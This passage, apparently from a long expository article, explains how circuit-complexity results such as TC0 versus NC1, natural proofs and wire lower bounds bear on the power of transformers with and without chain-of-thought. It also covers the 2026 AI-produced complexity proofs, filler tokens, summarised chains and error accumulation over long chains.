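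Håstad proved that this kind of collapse is impossible for circuits without majority gates. At every depth, some problem has small circuits but needs exponentially large ones with one layer fewer. Most theorists expect something similar for circuits with majority gates, but they are guessing by analogy, and experts, including Barrington, have guessed wrong about shallow computation before.

### Why proofs have stalled

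To prove that small circuits can't compute some function, researchers usually look for a property that the function has but no function with small circuits has. In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called such a proof "natural" if most functions have the property and a program can check for it efficiently, given a function's complete table of outputs. Most successful proofs of what weaker circuits can't compute, including Håstad's, fit this description.

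A natural proof also provides a test for randomness, because its property holds for most random functions but for none with small circuits. Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions to pass every such test, so that nobody without a function's short secret key can efficiently distinguish its outputs from random ones. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed candidate pseudorandom functions that TC0 circuits can compute, as the open-problem page *TC0 wires* recounts. If these functions are secure, no natural proof can show that a problem is outside TC0.

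### How weak the known bounds are

The best general bound for threshold circuits (circuits of majority-type gates) concerns parity and counts wires rather than gates. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs about

$$n^{1+c^{-d}}, \qquad c \approx 2.41,$$

wires to compute the parity of $n$ bits. For 1,024 bits, if we ignore constant factors, the formula gives about 3,400 wires at depth 2 and 1,100 at depth 5. At depth 10 it gives 1,025, which is one more than the number of input bits. The same bound applies to shuffles, since parity is a special case.

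Results for depth 2 are stronger but still far from what the argument needs. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) proves that a function in E^NP needs about $n^{2.5}$ gates. The previous, decade-old record was below $n^2$. E^NP is the very large class of problems that can be solved in exponential time with an instant solver for NP problems. Nobody can yet rule out that two layers of threshold gates, with $n^3$ gates in total, can solve every problem in that class.

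Ryan Williams developed another approach, which derives lower bounds from algorithms. If an algorithm can tell whether a circuit of a given type ever outputs 1, noticeably faster than by trying every input, then some hard problem has no small circuits of that type. According to *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR*, nobody has such an algorithm even for general polynomial-size threshold circuits with three layers. Finding one would show only that TC0 doesn't contain NQP, a class far above NC1.

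These gaps limit what anyone can prove about written steps without assuming a conjecture. If one rule must generate the model for every input length, one pass solves only problems in P, while a Turing machine that runs for $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps can solve problems outside P. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation converts those steps into about as many tokens, so a chain that long provably helps. For an input of 1,024 tokens, however, the chain would need about 2¹⁰⁰ tokens. If the one-pass model may have different weights for each input length, nobody has proved that even an exponentially long chain solves more than a one-pass model of polynomial width can.

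### A slightly better bound would settle the question

Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that the existing wire bound is close to what a proof of TC0 ≠ NC1 requires. Their proof relies on breaking a long list of shuffles into shorter lists of the same kind.

Suppose a constant-depth circuit could multiply $n$ shuffles with $n^3$ wires. For a million shuffles, that is 10¹⁸ wires. A designer could instead apply small copies of the circuit in four rounds:

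| Round | Shuffles per block | Blocks | Wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 2 | 30 | 3,334 | About 90 million |
| 3 | 170 | 20 | About 98 million |
| 4 | 20 | 1 | 8,000 |

The result is four times as deep but uses fewer than 300 million wires. The blocks can grow because each round leaves fewer products to combine. With more rounds, the number of wires gets closer and closer to $n$. If the original circuit has depth $d_0$ and $n^k$ wires, the excess in the exponent shrinks by a factor of about $k/(k-1)$ for every $d_0$ layers, so a circuit of depth $d$ needs about $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires, where

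$$c = \left(\frac{k}{k-1}\right)^{1/d_0} > 1.$$

So if TC0 = NC1, shuffles have circuits this small for some $c$ above 1. To prove TC0 ≠ NC1, it would be enough to show that some NC1-complete problem needs at least $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires for *every* $c$ above 1, once $d$ is large enough. The known bound has this form with $c = 2.41$. For 1,024 inputs and depth 10, lowering $c$ to 1.1 would raise the bound from 1,025 wires to about 15,000.

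Parity can't supply the missing bound because parity has circuits of nearly this size, with a larger value of $c$. A proof must therefore use some feature that makes shuffles or formulas harder than parity. As of August 2026, *TC0 wires* listed no improvement on 2.41 for parity or any NC1-complete problem. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký had earlier shown that a bound of $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ wires for evaluating formulas, with the same $\varepsilon > 0$ at every depth, would also be enough.

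### What the AI proofs of late 2026 changed

Between October and December 2026, AI models settled several famous problems in complexity theory. None of the results separates TC0 from NC1, but two are relevant to how safe it is to assume the two classes differ and how someone might prove it.

The first concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of $n$ variables meets a list of conditions with three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for it needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. Lance Fortnow describes the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is still 2 raised to a power, but that power grows only in proportion to

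$$\frac{n\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}},$$

which becomes an ever smaller fraction of $n$.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm, which an internal Claude model found without human input. Both algorithms also count the solutions.

The argument about written steps doesn't depend on this hypothesis, which concerns ordinary computers working on an NP-complete problem. The new algorithms don't make Williams's approach work for TC0 either, because rewriting a threshold circuit as a 3-SAT problem adds at least one variable per gate. A circuit with $n$ inputs and $n^2$ gates therefore becomes a problem with more than $n^2$ variables, on which the new algorithms are much slower than trying all $2^n$ inputs.

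The refutation still weakens the case for TC0 ≠ NC1 a little. That case rests partly on experts' failure to find a better method, and experts had missed a better method for 3-SAT for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that a later result, VP ≠ VNP, raised it to 96%.

L = BPL has less bearing on whether TC0 and NC1 differ. It means that random bits don't let a computer with logarithmic memory solve any more problems. The theorem equates L with a class that contains it, but TC0 and NC1 both lie within L, so it leaves open whether they are equal. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists L = BPL among 40 groups of theoretical computer science results from OpenAI's October release, none with a title about TC0 and NC1. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) notes that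 OpenAI later released a version for the proof checker Lean.

VP ≠ VNP is a lower bound, so it is closer to the kind of result the argument needs. It concerns algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers, and the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix. The permanent is the sum of the products obtained by choosing one entry from each row and column in every possible way and multiplying the entries in each choice. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent needs circuits of size $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, which is more than any polynomial. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

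In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that the matching statement for Boolean circuits would be that polynomial-size circuits of depth about $(\log n)^2$ can't solve certain counting problems. That doesn't follow from the algebraic theorem, because Boolean circuits may be much more powerful than algebraic ones. Even a proof of it would leave open whether TC0 and NC1 differ, because both classes lie below that depth.

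The proof method may matter more than the theorem. Both proofs end with diagonalization, which constructs a function that differs from each small circuit on at least one input. Aaronson expects this step to let the proofs avoid the natural-proofs barrier. Fortnow is more cautious and sees no technique yet that can handle ordinary circuits.

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) could still state in November that nobody had proved a superlinear bound on ordinary circuits for any function in NP. On 24 November, OpenAI posted a paper about matrix multiplication that contained a proof of such a bound. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, recounts that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it after publication.

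The bound concerns element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Take $2^w$ items of $2w$ bits each, so that the input has $N = 2w \cdot 2^w$ bits. For some $\eta > 0$ and all large enough $w$, a circuit of two-input gates needs more than

$$\frac{N(w^{\eta}-3)}{4}$$

gates, which grows in proportion to $N(\log N)^{\eta}$. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a related kind of network. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplies a Lean proof of the remaining step, that any Boolean circuit converts into such a network with only a linear increase in size. The proof gives no value for $\eta$.

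Element distinctness is nevertheless easy for shallow circuits. A circuit can compare every pair of items at once, using one gate per pair to check whether any bit differs and a final AND gate to check that every pair passed. Longer lists have more pairs (1,024 items have 523,776), but the depth stays the same. The problem is therefore in AC0, the lowest class on the ladder, so no bound on it can separate TC0 from NC1.

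The new bound doesn't satisfy Chen and Tell's condition either, because at any fixed depth $d$, $N(\log N)^{\eta}$ eventually falls below $N^{1+c^{-d}}$, and element distinctness isn't NC1-complete. The bound does carry over to circuits with majority gates, because a majority gate with $k$ inputs can be built from $O(k)$ two-input gates.

### Which modelling choices matter

**Fixed depth** is the assumption that matters most. Any particular model has a fixed depth and a fixed width, but the theorem allows width to grow with the length of the list while depth stays fixed. Real designers can add layers too. With the route-checking method, a ten-layer model with about 3,000 units in each small network can merge shuffles four at a time and handle 4¹⁰ of them, or just over a million. The theorem correctly predicts that a two-layer model would struggle, but that is as much a reason to add eight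 layers as to write out steps.

**Bounded precision** matters less. Chiang showed that the limit on one pass holds even with polynomially many bits per value, and it gets stricter if precision stays constant. Real models lie between these extremes.

**Polynomial size** is a poor guide to whether a model could be built. A width of $n^{10}$ is polynomial, but at $n$ = 1,024 it is 2¹⁰⁰, which is too large to build. A width of $n^{\log_2\log_2 n}$ grows faster than any polynomial, yet at the same length it is below $n^4$, and it overtakes $n^{10}$ only when $n$ exceeds 2¹⁰²⁴. Theorists use the polynomial boundary because it doesn't depend on the details of the machine, and because a polynomial number of polynomial-size parts still has polynomial size in total.

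**Failure on a single input** counts as failure in the main theorems. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) objected that neural networks approximate functions and don't always give the right answer. A model that gets one list in a billion wrong would satisfy nearly every user but still fail by the theorems' standard. The theorems therefore can't by themselves explain a difference of 20 or 30 percentage points on a benchmark. The objection applies less to the shuffle problem than to most problems, because a hard list can be converted into a random one.

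Requiring perfect accuracy also obscures the risk that errors accumulate as a model writes more steps. The constructions never make a mistake, but suppose a trained model gets each running product wrong with probability 1 in 1,000. If it can't recover from errors, it completes only about 36% of 1,024-step chains without one. A parallel method has fewer rounds in which an error can occur, although each round involves many merges.

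### The objection from asymptotics

The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, whereas real models have about a hundred layers and read inputs of limited length. This objection is very strong for shuffles. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, a hundred layers are enough for lists of up to 8.4 million shuffles, so such a model could handle any list that fits into a million-token context without writing out intermediate steps. Training may not find weights that do this, but the circuit bound wouldn't explain that failure.

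The usual reply is that the bounds describe how the required resources grow with the length of the list. When the list doubles, a model that writes running products needs twice as many tokens, while a model that answers immediately needs a few more layers or, if its depth is fixed, far more width. These growth rates help in deciding which resource to increase, though they don't predict the list length at which a given model will start to fail. Researchers can test them by training models of different sizes on lists of different lengths.

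The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that a famous conjecture about how running time grows can be false without changing anything for inputs that a computer could store. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the stated running time simply tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

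The same could happen with TC0 and NC1. Somebody might discover constant-depth circuits for shuffles that use $n^{1000}$ gates. The main theorem would lose its premise, but nobody could build the circuits, and a two-layer model would be no better at long lists than before. Neither a proof nor a refutation of TC0 ≠ NC1 would settle whether *compact* shallow circuits exist at realistic lengths, which is what matters in practice.

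The reply is more convincing for problems that seem to need much more depth. A circuit with 1,000 levels of 100 gates has 100,000 gates. At three tokens per gate, its description takes 300,000 tokens, which fits into a long context. Suppose each layer of a model could evaluate four levels at once. Four levels of two-input gates can depend on 16 values, so each layer would need lookup tables with up to 65,536 rows. The model would still need 250 layers to answer without a chain of thought, but only two to work through a gate-by-gate chain built for that circuit. So a model can have too few layers at a realistic input length, at least with the best general methods known. Nobody has proved that a shallower method doesn't exist.

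The table separates the results that need a conjecture from those that don't. "One pass" means that a model with a fixed number of layers answers without a chain of thought. The assumptions about TC0 allow a different circuit for each input length.

| Result | What it depends on | Does it hold if TC0 = NC1? |
|---|---|---|
| One pass solves only problems in TC0 | Nothing unproved | Yes |
| Written steps solve shuffles, arithmetic and given circuits with a fixed number of layers | Nothing unproved | Yes |
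| At constant precision, one pass needs more than polynomial width for parity and shuffles | Nothing unproved | Yes |
| A decoder with $L$ layers needs a width of about $n^{2^{-4L}}$ to compose $L$ functions at low precision | Nothing unproved | Yes |
| Chains longer than any polynomial solve more than one pass | Nothing unproved, if one rule generates the model for every length | Yes |
| At log precision, one pass needs more than polynomial width for shuffles, formulas and arithmetic | TC0 ≠ NC1 | No |
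| The same for linear equations | TC0 ≠ NC1 is enough | Unknown |
| The same for routes in undirected networks | TC0 doesn't contain L | Unknown |
| The same for evaluating a circuit given in the input | TC0 doesn't contain P | Unknown |
| Even depth that grows as a power of log $n$ isn't enough to evaluate such circuits at polynomial width | Some problem in P has no polynomial-size circuits that shallow | Unknown |

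## How many steps are needed, and is a short chain of any use?

If TC0 ≠ NC1, a model with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can't multiply long lists of shuffles with a chain whose length stays constant or grows only with log $n$. At any particular length, though, a short chain can do a lot. In the route-checking method, a layer with about 3,000 units merges four shuffles. A model that also writes running products can merge the latest one with as many new shuffles as its layers have room for:

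| Layers | Shuffles merged in the first pass | Tokens written for a list of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 341 |
| 2 | 16 | 69 |
| 3 | 64 | 17 |
| 4 | 256 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1 (the answer) |

With this method, a four-layer model of this size fails without chain of thought but succeeds with five tokens of it. As lists grow, however, the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to $n$. If the width can grow polynomially, each layer can merge about log $n$ shuffles, so $L$ layers need roughly $n/(\log n)^L$ tokens. For log-precision models, the known bounds do not settle whether a number of tokens between log $n$ and that figure is enough.

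### Constant and logarithmic chains

As explained earlier, chains of constant length or of about log $n$ tokens keep the model within TC0. In the logarithmic case, the circuit tries every possible chain in parallel. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the number of candidates is

$$V^{\log_2 n} = n^{\log_2 V},$$

which is polynomial in $n$. With 100,000 possible tokens and a list of 1,024, that is 10⁵⁰ candidates, so the theorem limits growth and doesn't make ten tokens useless at that length. At constant precision, Li and colleagues found that logarithmic chains don't even take a model beyond AC0.

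Merrill and Sabharwal point out that adding log $n$ layers is more powerful than adding log $n$ tokens, because about log $n$ layers are enough to multiply shuffles. An extra layer updates every position in the text, while an extra token passes on one choice from the vocabulary, or about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

### Linear chains when attention picks one position

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved much stronger bounds, without assuming any conjecture, for attention that puts all its weight on a single position. The numbers of layers and heads must stay fixed, but the bounds hold even if the width grows without limit, the weights differ for each input length, and the small network at each position can compute any function.

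| Problem | Tokens needed, up to a constant factor | A chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of $N$ bits | At least $N$ | The $N$ running parities |
| Middle digit of the product of two $N$-bit numbers | At least $N$ | About $N\log N$ tokens, using the Fourier transform |
| Median of $N$ numbers | At least $N$ | The lower half of the numbers, in order |
| Whether one-way links lead from one point to another | At least $\lvert E\rvert\log\lvert V\rvert$ | A record of a breadth-first search |

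In the last row, $\lvert E\rvert$ is the number of links and $\lvert V\rvert$ the number of points. Writing down the network takes about $\lvert E\rvert\log\lvert V\rvert$ bits, so this bound is also linear in the length of the input.

For a machine with a fixed number of states, this kind of transformer needs no chain if the machine's problem is in AC0. Otherwise, it needs a chain whose length grows linearly with the input. The shuffle problem includes parity as a special case, so under this kind of attention nobody can shorten the chain of running products by more than a constant factor.

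### The proof for parity

Each head reads only one position, but which position it picks can depend on the whole input. A single head can therefore compute the AND of $N$ bits, which depends on every bit, by searching for a 0. So the result doesn't follow just from the fact that parity depends on every bit.

The proof fixes some of the input bits to values that make the attention heads attend to them, until the remaining bits no longer affect anything the model writes.

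1. Choose values for some of the bits, leaving at least half of them free, so that each position in the input depends on at most $c$ free bits in every layer. The number $c$ depends on the layers and heads but not on $N$. An earlier theorem by Michael Hahn, one of the paper's authors, shows that this is possible.
2. The model computes the first token of the chain at the last input position. Fix the few free bits that this position depends on, and the first token is the same for every setting of the others.
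3. Now take a head at the position of that first token. For each position it could pick, work out the highest score that any setting of the free bits could produce. Find the position with the highest such score and fix the bits, at most $c$ of them, that produce it. No other position can now beat it, so the head always picks that one.
4. Do the same for every head in every layer. With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, this fixes at most $cHL$ bits, and the second token no longer depends on the rest.
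5. Continue along the chain. A chain of $T$ tokens uses up at most $cHLT$ bits.

If $cHLT$ is less than $N/2$, some bits are still free when the model gives its answer. Flipping one of them changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model is wrong on one of the two inputs. The chain must therefore have at least $N/(2cHL)$ tokens.

This bound is linear in $N$, but the constant is tiny. In Hahn's theorem, each layer replaces $c$ with at least $c(2^c+1)$. Starting from 1, that gives 3 after one layer, 27 after two and about 3.6 billion after three. For a three-layer model, the bound therefore exceeds one token only when the input has over ten billion bits. As with the width bounds, the real requirement may be far higher than the proof guarantees.

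### Why the bounds don't carry over to softmax

Softmax gives every position some weight, so every bit can affect a head's output, and step 3 fails because no choice of a few bits can remove the influence of the others. For parity, the bound is false at log precision, since a model that can count the 1s needs no chain. Multiplication and finding the median are also in TC0, so a wide enough softmax model can do them without a chain too. The linear bounds for these three tasks arise because single-position attention cannot count, which is a different limitation from the one behind the circuit argument.

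Amiri and colleagues defend their model by arguing that trained transformers rarely learn such counting solutions for long inputs. They trained two-layer softmax models to compute the parity of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when they wrote every running parity, or every second or third one, but not when the chain skipped more. For the median, models sometimes failed even when the chain left out only every other number. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some chain of less than linear length is both possible for softmax models and learnable.

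A proof that some everyday problem needs a much longer chain, such as one of length $n^2$, is unlikely soon. A chain can simulate a Turing machine with one token per step, so such a proof would also show that a Turing machine needs about $n^2$ steps to solve the problem. Bounds like this are extremely hard to prove, even for NP-complete problems.

### A limit on information flow

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) derives linear bounds from a different bottleneck, the amount of information that can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part. It models this bottleneck with the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). Wherever the text is cut, the later part receives a summary of $a$ bits, computed from the earlier part alone, and up to $b$ tokens from the earlier part, chosen based on the later part. Computation on both sides of the cut is unlimited.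 A problem is BAPO-hard if no constant $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of all lengths. With a chain of thought, this transfer happens again for each new token.

The paper proves that three BAPO-hard problems need at least linearly many tokens when $a$ and $b$ are constant:

- Majority asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s. A chain of about $n\log n$ tokens is enough.
- Triplet matching asks whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of some number $m$. A chain proportional to $n$ is enough.
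- Reachability needs at least as many tokens as there are links, up to a constant factor. A search of about $n^2$ tokens is enough for $n$ points, which matches the lower bound if the network has nearly every possible link.

The proofs resemble the one for parity. In each, two inputs with different answers contain the same decoy tokens, placed so that the model selects only decoys. There are more possible inputs than $a$-bit summaries, so some such pair also shares a summary, and the model writes the same chain for both. Each further token in the chain requires more decoys, and the input has room for enough of them unless the chain's length is linear in the input's.

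Some BAPO-hard problems need only short chains. Suppose each entry in a table of a million points to another entry, and the model has to follow 1,000 of these pointers. Writing down each entry it reaches takes only 1,000 tokens.

BAPO measures how much information the earlier part of the input must pass to the later part, which is separate from the depth of the computation. Five-card shuffles are easy in this model because the earlier part can send the product of its shuffles in seven bits, and the later part does the rest. So the standard example of a problem that needs serial steps needs no chain here. Majority is hard in this model because a count of up to $n$ doesn't fit into a constant number of bits, even though one layer of averaging attention can solve it. A BAPO bound therefore can't confirm the circuit argument, though it may describe a second reason why chains help.

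The unlimited computation also creates a loophole. If the chain copies the whole input, one side of any cut contains a complete copy and can solve the problem by itself, even one that no computer program can solve. Tomlinson and colleagues close the loophole for their own chains by requiring the summary of the earlier part to obey the same limits on information flow.

### What the token counts of two large models show

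Tomlinson and colleagues gave the three tasks to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with problem sizes from 5 to 101 and 500 examples per size. GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance with reasoning switched off, but was nearly perfect at every effort setting with reasoning on. Its reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the problem size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triplet matching at size 101, but its accuracy on majority fell to about 75%. On three BAPO-easy tasks, the models used far fewer tokens, and often no more for large inputs than for small ones.

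These counts measure the tokens the models wrote, which can be many more than the tasks required. When the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in exactly 50 or 100 words, accuracy on triplet matching and reachability recovered only partly. With 200 words, it was nearly perfect even at size 101. The experiment supports the claim that a fixed budget eventually becomes too small, but sizes up to 101 can't establish how the minimum budget grows with input size. On majority, GPT-5.2 often guessed a total instead of using the good method available to it, counting the digits one at a time.

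### Many short chains or one long one

An advantage of sampling many chains and taking a vote is that the chains can run at the same time. However, the theorem by Mirtaheri and colleagues described earlier shows that, if TC0 doesn't contain L, voting over chains of constant length can't solve their graph problem. A single chain of polynomial length can solve it by searching the graph to find which of the two points is connected to the starting point.

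To study longer chains, the paper replaces the transformer with a simpler procedure that queries one point at each step and gets back its neighbours. If the graph consists of two separate paths of length $L$, the procedure is right exactly half the time with at most $(L-2)/2$ queries and always right with $L-1$ queries.

A harder graph has a series of $d$ stages, each with a short route of length $l$ and a long one of length $2l$. The procedure can't tell which is which until it has followed them, and it may only query points it has already seen. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

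$$\text{accuracy} \le \tfrac12 + e^{-\frac34 d\delta^2}\quad\text{with } (1-\delta)\tfrac32\,ld \text{ queries},$$

$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - e^{-\frac12 d\delta^2}\quad\text{with } (1+\delta)\,2ld \text{ queries}.$$

With 400 stages and $\delta$ = 0.2, a chain 1.2 times as long as the shortest route beats a coin toss by a probability of at most about six in a million, so a vote would need tens of billions of chains to be reliable. A single chain twice as long succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

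These formulas apply to transformers only if a transformer can find the neighbours of at most one point per written token. Mirtaheri and colleagues argue that this is plausible but have not proved it, and a model with several layers might follow a few links per token.

Their experiments suggest that small trained models don't look far ahead. The researchers trained four-layer models on graphs with dead ends and up to five stages. Some models learned from examples that showed only the shortest route, others from examples of a full search, including wrong turns. On five-stage graphs, the search-trained models always found a valid route, and the models trained on shortest routes never did. On smaller graphs, the models trained on shortest routes succeeded about as often as they would have by choosing a branch at random at each junction. With five stages, the chance of finding a valid route that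 way is 1 in 768.

Even with a checker that picked out any valid chain among the samples, the number of short chains needed grew exponentially with the number of stages. When the researchers cut the search-trained model's chains to different lengths, one longer chain always beat several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. Three 32-billion-parameter language models behaved similarly on a two-stage graph. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance, partly because they first described their approach, and voting helped only beyond that point.

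Once a chain is long enough to finish the search, making it longer helps little, and extra samples are a better use of computation. Graph search also favours long chains more than most problems do. If one short chain solves a problem 60% of the time and errors are independent, a vote among several such chains works well.

### Summarising the chain and starting again

A long computation often needs little memory. A puzzle solver may try millions of positions but only has to remember the current one and the choices still open. An ordinary chain of thought keeps the full history, and the model has to search through it to produce each new token.

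Brösamle and Eckstein analyse a method in which the model writes some reasoning, ends it with a summary, discards the rest and continues from the summary. They prove that a low-precision softmax model can simulate any Turing machine this way. The model's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the machine's memory, whereas an ordinary chain requires them to grow with the logarithm of the machine's running time. The total number of tokens is proportional to the running time plus the input length, but the amount of text the model reads at any one time is proportional only to the memory.

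For a machine that runs for a billion steps and uses a thousand cells of tape, summarising the chain reduces the logarithm from 30 to 10, ignoring constant factors, so the saving in depth and width is modest. The saving in attention is much larger, because an ordinary chain compares about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of positions and a summarised one compares about 10¹².

If the model summarises after every few steps, it uses nearly all its tokens for copying, and if it waits too long, the text grows. In the construction, each stretch of reasoning is about as long as the summary it started from. The memory also has to hold the input, so a summary can't be shorter than the part of the question the model still needs.

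Brösamle and Eckstein tested the idea by training small models to imitate a search program on very hard Sudokus. With summaries, a six-layer model of width 512 did about as well as deeper models. With ordinary chains, a six-layer model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens failed well before that length. Longer training helped only a little, and increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, but adding two layers solved the problem.

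That result fits a theory in which longer ordinary chains require larger models, and it counts against the view that the model runs out of precision. However, it comes from a single task, Sudoku, which suits summaries unusually well because the grid stays the same size however long the search takes. A larger model with 12 layers was trained only on solutions of up to 4,096 tokens. With summaries, it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between one and nine million tokens each.

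### When a chain is too long

Each step is easier if it does less, but every step is also another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model merges $k$ shuffles per token and gets each token wrong with probability

$$0.0001 + 0.000001\,k^2.$$

The constant part accounts for mistakes such as reading the wrong position, and the other part grows with the difficulty of the merge. For 1,024 shuffles, the model is right about 90% of the time if it merges one shuffle per token, 98% if it merges ten, and 90% if it merges a hundred, so the best chain has about 100 tokens, even though the model could write 1,000.

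Tomlinson and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wu and others, who found that accuracy rises and then falls as chains get longer. They also cite Y. Feng, Kempe and others, who found that longer chains were associated with lower accuracy on mathematical and scientific questions. That correlation is weak evidence that longer chains reduce accuracy, because models tend to write more when a question is hard.

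Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the error rate per step rises along the chain, because attention must search more and more text for the current state. They tested models on puzzles that require a sequence of moves to turn one arrangement into another. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles whose shortest solution had 10 moves, 34% of those with 30 and fewer than 10% of those with more than 50. If the chance of an error were the same at every move, 78% at 10 moves would imply about 47% at 30, rather than 34%.

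Their model gives step $i$ an error rate of $\epsilon_0 + gi$, so the chance of $m$ correct steps in a row is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{g\,m(m+1)}{2}\right).$$

With $\epsilon_0$ = 0.02 and $g$ = 0.001, this gives 77% at 10 moves, 34% at 30 and 10% at 50. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose the parameters to fit the accuracy data and didn't measure errors at each step.

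A more serious problem is that the length of the shortest solution isn't the length of the chain. A 30-move puzzle is also much harder than a 10-move one because there are far more sequences to consider, so accuracy could fall because of the search and not because the model loses track of the state. Guo and colleagues also found that, across twelve models, accuracy was between 17% and 42% with a written chain and between 76% and 94% when the model could hand the computation to a program. Training on solutions of the best length added less than one percentage point. The program result is evidence that the models execute steps unreliably, but a program also does the searching, so the comparison doesn't separate the two causes either.

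The Sudoku results show that transformers are not generally limited to a few dozen steps. The summarising model solved 92 of 100 puzzles that each take at least a million tokens, so it made a fatal error at most about once in every 12 million tokens. It had learned one fixed procedure from exact examples, and it never had to find its place in more than a short stretch of text.

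## Must the steps carry information, or would filler tokens do?

A fixed-depth model can multiply a long list of shuffles if it writes out the running product at each step. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no polynomial number of filler tokens (also called "pause tokens" or "padding") can replace those written steps. But filler tokens do give a model more room for work it can do in parallel, so on easier problems they can replace extra width.

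### Dots add positions but no depth

When a four-layer model reads 100 shuffles followed by 1,000 dots, the dots give it 1,000 more places to hold partial results. But a result computed at a dot in layer 3 can only feed into layer 4. It can't re-enter at layer 1, as a written running product does, because the next token is a dot whatever the result was.

Having the model write the dots itself makes no difference, as long as it always writes the same number, because one pass over the whole text would give the same values. The model stays within TC0 with polynomially many dots, as it does with any other prompt of polynomial length.

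In the route-checking method, for instance, dots could replace units in the small network, with one dot for each route in each block, so the input would grow instead of the model's width. If each level merges shuffles in groups of four, the first level needs 256 × 3,125 = 800,000 dots for a list of 1,024 shuffles. With only two levels of merging, the first level needs more than 10²⁴ dots.

### A problem that dots do help with

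In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use dots as filler tokens. In their main task, 3SUM, the input is a list of short digit strings, and the model has to output whether any three add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because the digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10 in both places.

The number of triples grows with $n^3$, while a layer of attention compares only about $n^2$ pairs of positions. Adding dots can give the model enough positions to check every triple. The model uses each dot to add one pair of strings, searches the list in the next layer for a third string that completes the sum, and checks at the last position whether any dot has a match. The computation at each dot doesn't depend on the other dots, so the method needs only a few layers.

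The researchers trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 10 million examples. On inputs of 12 three-digit strings, it was 100% accurate with dots. Without them it reached 66%, close to guessing, despite training five times as long. With six strings, it could learn the task with or without dots. The second task required matching pairs after undoing a transformation that the prompt revealed only at its end. The best accuracy on that task was 93.6% with dots, 95.1% with a written chain of thought and 78.7% with neither.

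The model learned to use dots only when it was trained in a particular way. Half of its training examples had written chains in place of the dots, and these chains listed the sum of every pair, which the model could compute in parallel using the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Accuracy also stayed at the baseline in eight of nine runs when the written chains were more like human reasoning, with later steps depending on earlier results.

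3SUM is in AC0, since a circuit can check all the triples at once, so the experiment doesn't conflict with the circuit argument. It shows that a gain from extra tokens isn't by itself evidence of serial reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the model needed the filler dots. The researchers cite a theoretical estimate that a 10-million-parameter model could handle lists of up to 10,000 strings in one pass, though they consider it unrealistic.

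### Which problems enough dots can solve

Two papers in 2025 determined exactly what a polynomial number of filler tokens adds. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade let the width grow with log $n$ and proved that such models can solve exactly the problems in AC0 at constant precision and those in TC0 at log precision.

Their construction gives every gate and every wire of a circuit its own filler token and stores the wiring in the position encodings. One layer of the model copies the gates' outputs to the wires, and the next combines the wires at each gate, so the model needs two layers for each level of the circuit. The four-gate circuit from earlier, which checks the rule about the third bit, has six wires and four levels. It would take ten filler tokens and eight layers, while the written chain took four tokens and two layers.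 A circuit with 1,000 levels would take 2,000 layers with filler tokens but still only two with a written chain.

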